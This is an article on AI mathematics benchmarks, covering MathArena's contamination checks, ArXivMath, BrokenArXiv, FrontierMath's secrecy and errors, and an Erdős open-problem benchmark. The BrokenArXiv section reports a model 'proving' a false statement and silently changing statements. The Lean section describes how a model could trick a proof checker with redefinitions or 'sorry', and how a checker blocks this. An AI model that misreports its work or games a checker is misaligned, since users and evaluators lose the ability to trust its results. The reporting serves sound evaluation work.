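Balunovic and colleagues used a web-searching AI tool to look for the AIME 2025 problems and found that eight of the 30 had already appeared online in similar form, mostly on question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange. They also found one HMMT problem on a puzzle site.

The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b* these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when one divides the other. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. Other matches were looser, with different numbers or the same technique in a different setting.

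According to the paper, the eight problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models, which could have solved them anyway, but less convincing for weak ones. The eight problems make up 27% of the exam, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, scored only 25% in total.

The MathArena team relies on competition organisers to check that their problems are original. The organisers check against other competitions, but they can't search every forum post where a student asked something similar.

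### How the competitions ran out

Balunovic and colleagues predicted that final-answer competitions might saturate as early as 2026. The team's second paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 97% on both the 2026 AIME and HMMT. A later listing of MathArena's results gives it 100% on the AIME. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AIME 2025 as a legacy evaluation.

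Scores on proof competitions also rose quickly. No model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored above 5% on it, but GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. The official jury of the 2025 Putnam graded AI solutions, and a DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. In July 2026, a year after GPT-5 scored 38% on the IMO, models from two Chinese companies each scored 100%, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

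The team first tried to stay ahead of the models by collecting the hardest competition problems. For a set called Apex, it searched the 2025 contests for problems that Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 each failed on all four attempts. Late in the process it had 24, but closer checking cut these to 12 because the other half had faults in the question or solution that made them unsolvable. Selecting problems that every model misses also selects faulty ones. By spring 2026 the best score on the remaining 12 was 80%, so the set had stayed difficult for less than a year.

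Old competitions are still useful for smaller models. *USA* (September 2026), a paper on training language agents, used AIME 2025 and HMMT 2026 for testing and noted that recent problems reduce the risk of contamination for models with earlier training cutoffs. But AIME 2025 took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, so models trained since then may have its problems in their training data.

### Questions from last month's papers

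Models still had room to improve on research-level mathematics in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 74%, according to the conference abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks*. Thousands of mathematics papers with new results appear every month on arXiv, the main preprint server, and MathArena now turns those results into questions. It built the early editions of ArXivMath, its final-answer test, in four steps.

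1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the month's abstracts and wrote about 200 questions, each with one answer that a program could check.
2. The same model read the full papers and filtered the questions. It added conditions that the abstract had left out, dropped questions whose answer a reader could guess from earlier work, dropped papers that mentioned using AI, and checked online that the authors had published in the field before.
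3. A member of the team reviewed the remaining questions and removed any doubtful ones, which left about 30.
4. After the models had answered, the team looked again, because answers sometimes reveal an ambiguity. It removed questions with serious, confirmed faults and otherwise changed very little, since rewording a question could favour models that had already seen it.

An edition of around 50 questions costs about $100 to make, or about $2 per question, plus a day of human review. GPQA cost about $270 per question. Testing the models costs more than making the questions. Gemini 4 Argon costs $11.49 per problem, and judging from the published percentages, around 370 questions are in current use, so running that model once on all of them would cost over $4,000. The team skipped the July 2026 edition for lack of funds.

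MathArena retires each edition after three months, so the current score is always based on recent papers. The models have no internet access during the test because a search would find the answers in those public papers. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test less realistic, since people often let these models search when using them for mathematics.

In August 2026 the team began drawing questions from the papers themselves instead of their abstracts, and began using a language model instead of a rule-based program to compare answers. Editions also grew. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a dataset of research-level problems, reports 17, 23, 32, 30 and 41 questions for the five editions from December 2025 to April 2026. Judging by the published percentages, the three from August to October had 57, 53 and 47.

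### Final answers, false claims and formal proofs

ArXivMath accepts a correct answer without a proof, so a good guess is sometimes enough. One question from December 2025 concerns networks of one-way links in which no node has more than four links. The task is to find the largest share of nodes that might have to be deleted to leave no closed loops. A network of five nodes, each linked to all the others, shows that the answer is at least 2/5, which 89.6% of attempts gave. The correct answer is 3/7, based on a seven-node network that the paper's authors had found and that the other 10.4% of attempts also found. None of those correct attempts properly proved that no network requires deleting a larger share. Several of the wrong attempts cited earlier theorems that did not exist or were irrelevant.

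BrokenArXiv tests whether a model will claim to prove something false. The pipeline changes a true result into a plausible statement that contradicts it, then tells the model to try to prove that statement. One question comes from a paper on the Lights Out puzzle, where pressing a node of a network toggles its light and those of its neighbours. The paper shows that pressing every node is the only way to turn all the lights off exactly when every node has an even number of neighbours and the number of matchings is odd. (A matching is a set of links that share no nodes, and the empty set counts.) The false version replaces "matchings" with "perfect matchings", which cover every node. A square refutes it. The square has seven matchings, so pressing all four corners is its only solution, but it has just two perfect matchings. Almost all the models found this counterexample, but Claude Opus 4.6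 failed in three of four attempts. It "proved" the false statement once, and twice corrected it without saying so.

The judge, another language model, gives no points for a proof of the false statement, one for correcting it without saying so, two for admitting that the proof is incomplete or the statement has been changed, and three for saying that the statement is false. Before August, the top score was two, and a model could earn it by saying it couldn't find a proof. Under the new scale, a model that always does this gets 66.7%. No open model beat that baseline in the autumn results.

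The scale makes high scores harder to interpret. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in 168 responses. It said the statement was false in 77 and that it could not prove it in the other 91. These responses scored 82%, although the model called the statement false in fewer than half of them. To check whether models were just as cautious with true statements, the team gave GPT-6.1 Sol the original true statements behind the September edition. It claimed a full proof in 66% of responses, compared with 2% for the false versions.

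ArXivLean asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so models can't score by guessing and no judge has to grade the proofs. Formalising the questions is expensive, so a new edition comes out only every three months. A reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs a model could reasonably formalise, because models score near zero otherwise. An early edition included a main theorem whose proof fills a 17-page paper, and no model came close to proving it. The difficulty of ArXivLean therefore depends heavily on one reviewer's judgement, more so than in the other two tests.

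| Edition | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath, August | 96.5% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| ArXivMath, September | 91.5% | 82.1% | 87.7% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| ArXivMath, October | 90.4% | 79.8% | 83.0% | 45.7% | 38.3% |
| BrokenArXiv, August | 86.3% | 77.4% | 54.2% | 64.3% | 46.7% |
| BrokenArXiv, September | 82.7% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 63.5% | 49.7% |
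| BrokenArXiv, October | 80.2% | 77.8% | 39.8% | 58.0% | 49.7% |
| ArXivLean, September | 35.8% | 47.2% | 39.6% | 17.0% | no score |

The leading model is already close to saturating ArXivMath, less than a year after the benchmark's first edition. ArXivLean has the most room left for models to improve, and the team points out that it could be made harder by asking for proofs or disproofs of unsolved problems.

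### From under 20% to 80.6%

The team can't afford to run every model on every edition, so it estimates a single figure that it calls expected performance. It uses item response theory, the kind of statistical model that the audit of GPQA's answer key relied on. Each model *m* has an ability θ, and each question *q* has a difficulty *d* and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is

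*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − *d*))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% on a question with α = 1 and 95% on one with α = 3. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty and α from all results so far, including those on retired benchmarks. A model's expected performance is then its average over the questions in current use, using its real results on questions it has attempted and predicted results on the rest.

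On this measure o4-mini, the best model in May 2025, scores 17.6%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the leader in autumn 2026, scores 80.6%. The o4-mini score is an estimate, because the team stops running old models. Dekoninck and colleagues tested such estimates by hiding one benchmark result at a time and predicting it from the rest. Their predictions were off by an average of 5.5 points across 258 cases. The error may be larger for a model as far behind as o4-mini, but not nearly large enough to explain the 63-point rise. Such errors do matter for close rankings. GPT-6 Astra's score of 77.8%, for example, has a 95% interval from 73.4% to 82.2%, which includes GPT-6.1 Sol's score.

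The percentages are meaningful only for the questions in use at the time. In the spring version of the paper, performance across all of MathArena's benchmarks was 84%, up from 45% a year before. By autumn the best model scored only 80.6%, because the team had retired the easy competitions and the models faced harder questions. Anyone who followed only the headline number would have seen no progress, although the models had improved considerably. Every live benchmark has the problem of linking scores between editions.

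### Scores that come out too low or depend on the question writer

Most of the mistakes the team reports in its own testing made models look worse than they were. On Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming puzzles, the team first limited models to 20 runs of their code. Raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did worse when the instructions included "think step by step", and nobody found out why. Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of space on hard problems until the team switched on a setting that its developer had marked as outdated.

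The team's main safeguard is to reproduce a developer's published results before releasing its own. This works for an exam like the AIME, for which every developer reports results. Last month's ArXivMath has no published figure to compare with, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for longer.

Scores also depend on which model writes the questions. In one experiment the team had three models each write 65 questions from the September papers, and did not review them. The same four models ranked in the same order on all three sets, but their scores varied a lot. Gemini 4 Argon got 76% of the questions written by GPT-6.1 Sol and 52% of its own. A live benchmark's difficulty may therefore change unintentionally when its question writer is upgraded, as happened with ArXivLean between June and September.

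To show that ArXivMath's machine-written questions are a meaningful measure, Dekoninck and colleagues compared models' scores on it with their scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions human experts wrote. The correlation across 28 models was 0.95. This is reassuring, but almost any two mathematics tests would correlate highly across models that range from weak to the strongest.

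### Before and after a model's release

If models had trained on old editions of a competition, they should do better on editions from before their release than on later ones. Dekoninck and colleagues found that performance on the two is almost always consistent. This is encouraging, but its weight as evidence depends on how much contamination the comparison could have detected.

The table shows the expected gap between a partly leaked older edition and a clean newer one, calculated with the formula for memorised answers and assuming that both have 50 questions of equal difficulty.

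| True accuracy | Gap if the model memorised 20% of the older edition | Gap if it memorised half | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 points | 30 points | about 10 points |
| 60% | 8 points | 20 points | about 9 points |
| 90% | 2 points | 5 points | about 5.5 points |

A single comparison can detect that a middling model memorised half the problems in an edition, but not that it memorised 20% of them. In a model as strong as GPT-6.1 Sol, even a 50% leak would go undetected. Averaging over many models would help if most of them had the same leak, but checking each model's scores for consistency doesn't average across models.

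Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show how hard it is to tell whether a leak has inflated a model's score. The model scored 64.2% on the September questions and 45.7% on the October ones, as would be expected if the earlier edition had leaked. But the gap is only about two standard errors, and the other four models in the table also did slightly worse in October.

The release date is also an imperfect dividing line, because a model's training data may end months earlier. If a model released in October has a June training cutoff, the August edition is older than the model but newer than its training data, so comparing August with November compares two clean editions. The comparison can reveal a leak only on editions from before the cutoff, and the three-month rule retires most of those before a new model is tested. Cutoffs do sometimes fall close to an edition's date, as with Claude Mythos 5.1 and the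 June questions.

Sometimes a model's answers are better evidence of whether it has learned a question's source paper. GPT-6.1 Sol got one September question wrong all four times the team asked it, twice about the true statement and twice about the false one. Each time it relied on a 1996 theorem that the source paper had just refuted with a counterexample. It would be unlikely to do this if it had learned the paper.

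None of this would reveal training on the same type of question, which raises scores on old and new editions alike. The materials for such training are public. The dataset that accompanies *Beyond Benchmarks* includes questions made from papers as old as 2010, and AIMS's *MathArena Platform*, a Stanford database, has full records of models' attempts at the recent tests. When the MathArena team ran its own pipeline on older papers and fine-tuned a small model on almost 6,000 of the resulting questions, the model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. The smaller gain could well be real mathematical skill, while the larger one may come more from learning to recognize altered theorems.

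Developers of such training sets check for overlap. *ResearchMath-14K* searched for any run of 14 words shared with 143 ArXivMath problems and found none, after confirming that the search could recover 71 deliberately planted problems. But different models can write questions about the same theorem without sharing 14 words in a row.

The consistency finding may also not last. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) argues that contamination worsened sharply within a month and has spread from the later stages of training to base models. MathArena's results run only to the October edition. If the trend is real, it should show first in the retired editions, whose answers have been online longest.

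## FrontierMath: problems kept secret

MathArena draws its questions from public papers, so its team has to keep replacing them. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It instead keeps almost all of the problems secret and gives the same ones to each new model.

### How the problems are made

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad and Fields medalists. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required each problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Many answers are therefore very large numbers. The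 Putnam zigzag problem in LiveMathBench would not meet this requirement, because a straight line through two easy cases gives the right formula.

One of the few published samples concerns Artin's conjecture on primitive roots. A number is a primitive root of a prime if its powers leave every possible non-zero remainder when divided by that prime. For example, 3 is a primitive root of 7 because its powers leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. The conjecture is about how often a given number is a primitive root as the prime varies.

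Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers, based on ratings by mathematicians. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of early doctoral research. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in 2025. The mathematicians who wrote its problems, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field and condensed the result into one question. Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day meeting to finish the set.

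| Tiers | Problems at first | Private at first | Problems since June 2026 | Private since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 300 | 290 | 295 | 285 |
| 4 | 50 | 48 | 43 | 41 |

Epoch AI has published 12 problems as samples and calculates its scores from the private ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds per run, and it submits its answer as a short program. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens, counting both what it reads and what it writes, but at 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the token limit rose tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. Epoch AI then retested a selection of strong models, so older scores aren't strictly comparable with newer ones.

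One practical advantage of secrecy is that models can use the internet during tests, which MathArena's method rules out. FrontierMath's problems aren't online, so Epoch AI considers web search legitimate and has allowed it in some tests. Search can make a real difference. In the runs behind *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a 2025 Epoch AI analysis, ChatGPT Agent was the only model with a search tool, and it solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

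A published result can still make a secret problem easier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

### Who paid, and who can see the problems

None of the six models that Epoch AI tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, included an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

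A January 2025 LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this. Epoch AI had required the authors to keep their problems strictly confidential. They signed non-disclosure agreements and could not discuss problems by email or use common online editors. The poster thought most of them believed that nobody outside Epoch AI would see the questions.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms of the arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a harder set, which became Tier 4. By the time GPT-5.4 came out in 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them,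 along with 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the remaining problems and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied under the LessWrong post that the contract had barred the organisation from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until around the o3 launch. He called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Many of the authors, however, didn't know about any sponsor. Epoch AI's later clarification acknowledges that the contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, and that it had not done so systematically.

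Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI staff said publicly that the company had neither trained on FrontierMath data nor used it to guide the development of o1 or o3. One problem author answered that even a written agreement would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check compliance, and people often train on test data without noticing.

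Other critics worried less about training than about testing. A developer that holds the problems can run them as often as it likes on small models and early versions, and keep whichever changes raise the score. The agreement that Besiroglu described does not cover this. Some critics also thought that authors had contributed problems to warn the world about dangerous capabilities, but had instead given one company a target. A commenter who disagreed asked what harm this did, given that developers already have huge supplies of hard problems to train on. The reply was that a good, hard test is much scarcer than training data. That seems right to me for 2025, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's published scores were honest.

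The economist Paul Romer went further in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, writing of the "collapse" of FrontierMath and quoting a Reddit comment by Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. Glazer confirmed that OpenAI had tested o3 in-house and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% result. He believed the score was legitimate, but said he couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had not seen. That problem set was still in development, although Besiroglu's reply had described it as if it already existed.

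### What the withheld problems can reveal

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, but Epoch AI can compare a model's scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. A model that had memorised solutions should score higher on the first group. Epoch AI published this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | Number | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the solutions | 237 | 52% |
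| Tiers 1–3, solutions withheld | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4, OpenAI has problems and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4, problems and solutions withheld | 20 | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3 the gap is ten points, with a standard error of about 7.6. By the formula for memorised answers, a model with a true accuracy of 42% would show a ten-point gap if it had memorised 17% of the solutions OpenAI has. Given the standard error, the model could have memorised anywhere from none to about 40% of them. In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro instead did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a similar result for the earlier GPT-5 Pro. Five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once in two runs were among the 20 withheld ones.

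So there is no sign of large-scale memorisation, at least in these two models. But the comparison is weak evidence in Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has the text of all the problems and could have worked out the missing solutions itself. It also can't detect the use that worried critics most. If OpenAI used the benchmark to find training methods that really improve a model's mathematics, scores would rise on both groups.

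Results from other companies are more reassuring about what the scores mean. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led all four tiers even though its developer, Anthropic, has no access to the private problems, so a company evidently doesn't need OpenAI's privileges to do well.

Testing can leak problems too, because Epoch AI has to send them to whichever company runs the model. For data security, it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another firm, Fireworks. Requests there failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290.

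Developers' own scores are harder to check. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, but Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better set-up, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Nobody outside the two organisations could rerun the test to find out why the scores differed.

### The errors that secrecy hid

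Mathematicians reviewed every problem before launch, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rates of other large benchmarks and promised to reduce it, but the actual rate was about eight times the estimate.

Epoch AI found the first two faults in January 2026, both in Tier 4. An error in one problem's grading program had caused five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to lose credit for correct answers. The other problem contained an error in the question itself. Epoch AI also corrected a public sample problem that did not ask what its author had intended, after several models had correctly solved it as written.

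According to 量子位, OpenAI then found more errors than it expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. In a notice of 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

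The corrected benchmark came out on 12 June.

| Tiers | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed much the same, as one would expect if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by about the same proportion. Suppose no model could get credit for a faulty problem. With 43% of the problems faulty, a model that could solve 87% of the sound ones would score only 50%, and a model that could solve 60% would score 34%. Both would look much weaker than they were, but the stronger model would still be ahead.

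The real effect was probably smaller, because some faulty problems still had an answer key that a good solver could match, but it was large enough to distort forecasts. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis had concluded from many repeated runs that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Across 32 runs, GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Some of the problems that seemed beyond the models must have been impossible to get right.

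The errors lasted so long partly because the problems were secret. Anyone could download GPQA's questions, so Twitter users were able to find a badly worded physics question. Only FrontierMath's authors and reviewers, Epoch AI's staff and OpenAI could check its problems for errors. OpenAI's access, which critics had objected to, therefore helped to repair the benchmark.

Publication alone would not have solved the problem, however. The Artin sample contained a formula that made no sense as written, and apparently nobody reported it in the first four months after publication. Few people can check such problems, and fewer will spend hours on someone else's. Models can now do this cheaply, which is probably why the 2026 audit found so many more errors than the original reviewers did.

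Models used as the first check are most likely to flag a problem when their own answer differs from the key. If they make the same mistake as the problem's author, nobody checks the problem again, so the remaining errors will tend to reward models for wrong answers. The mathematicians' review did at least prevent the models from changing the key by themselves.

### Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

The last column of this table counts the private problems that any model had solved in any run so far.

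| Date | Leading model | Score | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | (launch of Tier 4) | about 5% | 3 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 9 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 20 of 48 |
| June 2026, corrected set | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | – |
| September 2026, corrected set | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | all |

The corrections explain part of the jump between early 2026 and June. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems. Up to 19 of the 48 were faulty, so at least 29 were sound, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved at most 62% of the sound ones. On that estimate, the corrections account for at most about half of the 50-point rise, and better models account for the rest.

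GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. In September 2026 it also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after 14 months. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved if any model has answered it correctly in any run, so every problem can count as solved even though Astra's score is below 100%. Epoch AI had once written beside its sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

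A model can reach a correct answer without solving the problem as its author intended. The first three Tier 4 successes relied on true assumptions that the models had not justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, contributed the last problem to be solved. He said that models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise as a whole. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the withheld problems than on those OpenAI had, and Anthropic's model reached 88% without any access. Secrecy seems to have kept the answers from the models, but the problems stayed equally hard while the models improved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved, so there was no answer key to protect. GPT-6 Astra had solved two of them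 by the time it solved the remaining Tier 4 problems.

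## Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data, on a web page or in a developer's copy of the test. A benchmark of unsolved problems can therefore publish every question. Its owner doesn't need to replace them every month, as MathArena does with its questions from new papers, or keep them secret, as Epoch AI does with Tiers 1 to 4 of FrontierMath. But the owner has no answer key, so they need another way to mark the solutions.

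Knowing that a problem is unsolved is also harder than it sounds. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, didn't know about. A problem listed as open may therefore have a published answer that a model has read. This is most likely for obscure problems, since specialists would soon notice a paper that settled a famous one.

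### Marking without an answer key

One way to grade answers to unsolved problems is to ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. HorizonMath, with 101 problems, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 50, do this. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the drawbacks in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit the format. Sometimes the object doesn't exist, so no model can succeed. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its 50 problems are unsolvable for such reasons. The checking programs can also be faulty. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

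The other way is to require a complete proof in Lean, the language that MathArena uses for ArXivLean. Someone writes the problem as a Lean statement, the model submits a proof of the statement or of its negation, and a program checks every step. Nobody needs to know in advance whether the statement is true.

The first problem in Bloom's database, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of *n* such numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. A model can succeed by proving the conjecture or by showing that the largest member can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture, settling a question that Erdős dated to 1931.

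A Lean submission is a computer program, so a model could try to trick the checker. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or leave a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, uses a checker called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator compiles the submission in a sealed environment and confirms that it proves exactly the official statement, with the same definitions and only Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the proof again through Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each logical step. Evaluators can therefore accept a proof without trusting the model, as long as they trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment.

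### The 68 conjectures

When FrontierMath Erdős came out, Bloom's database had 1,217 problems, 652 of them open. He had earlier criticised people for using his list to measure AI progress, because its problems vary hugely in difficulty and many were so obscure that nobody had tried hard to solve them. For the benchmark, he chose the open problems he found most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026.

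The benchmark contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems, and the conjectures are not fully independent. One problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each, so a single discovery could earn three points. Seven more conjectures concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of numbers has a different sum, and one new idea about these sets might settle several.

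Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It has no network access but can use Lean, algebra software, and an offline copy of 476,000 pure-mathematics arXiv papers dated up to 2022. It therefore can't look up a recent solution during the test, although its training data may include newer papers.

### Two solutions for $20,000

Epoch AI announced the first results on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, and it solved three more.

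| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheaper disproof of problem 1 came from the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom don't count it because it went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software tracked spending at the rates of a model about half as expensive. Failed attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated all the costs and kept only solutions under $300. But the model had paced its work using an incorrect budget display, so its 3% is not quite the score it would have got under the stated rules.

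With the $300 limit, the run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solutions, or over $44,000 each. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures without solving any.

A score of two out of 68 gives only a rough idea of a model's ability. If the problems were independent, it would be compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%. A score of zero would be compatible with any rate up to about 4%, so the official run alone can't show that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models. The repeated attempts are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models each tried both problems once more and failed.

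The test does not distinguish between those four models. Claude Fable 5 led all four tiers of FrontierMath in June, but it has the same score as GPT-5.5 on this test. Every model failed the same 66 of the 68 problems in the official run. These problems added to the cost of the test without helping to compare the models.

A model may solve a previously unsolved item if it is given more attempts. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Balakin, Bóna and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level questions with known answers. After five leading models made one attempt each, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty attempts each by three of those models reduced that to 16, and a few attempts by two models that reason at greater length reduced it to two. Repeated attempts have been much less productive on the Erdős problems, at least with GPT-6 Astra and Epoch AI's budgets.

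The solutions to problem 126 also provide some evidence against memorisation. Erdős asked whether the number of primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers must grow faster than log *n*. GPT-6 Astra's four proofs used three distinct arguments, which showed that this number grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. A model reproducing a leaked proof would probably have given the same argument every time.

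### A 64-year-old conjecture with a short proof

Nobody can measure the difficulty of an open problem, because the only evidence is that people have failed to solve it. Bloom chose problems that many people had tried, but such problems may still have short, easy solutions.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, turned out to have a short solution. A graph is a network of points (vertices) joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices, if *n* is at least *k*. Mathematicians had proved many special cases.

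GPT-6 Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. Write the vertices in some order, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and pick a later position *j* such that *v*₁ and *v*ⱼ share an edge. If the graph has *m* edges, there are 2*m*(*n* − 2)! orderings for each *j*. Since *j* can take *n* − 1 values, the total number of choices is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. For any tree with *k* vertices, an argument by induction shows that the same total is at most

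*C* + (*k* − 2)*n*!,

where *C* counts the choices in which the vertices from *v*₁ to *v*ⱼ contain a copy of the tree rooted at *v*₁. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, *C* is zero, so 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*! and therefore *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

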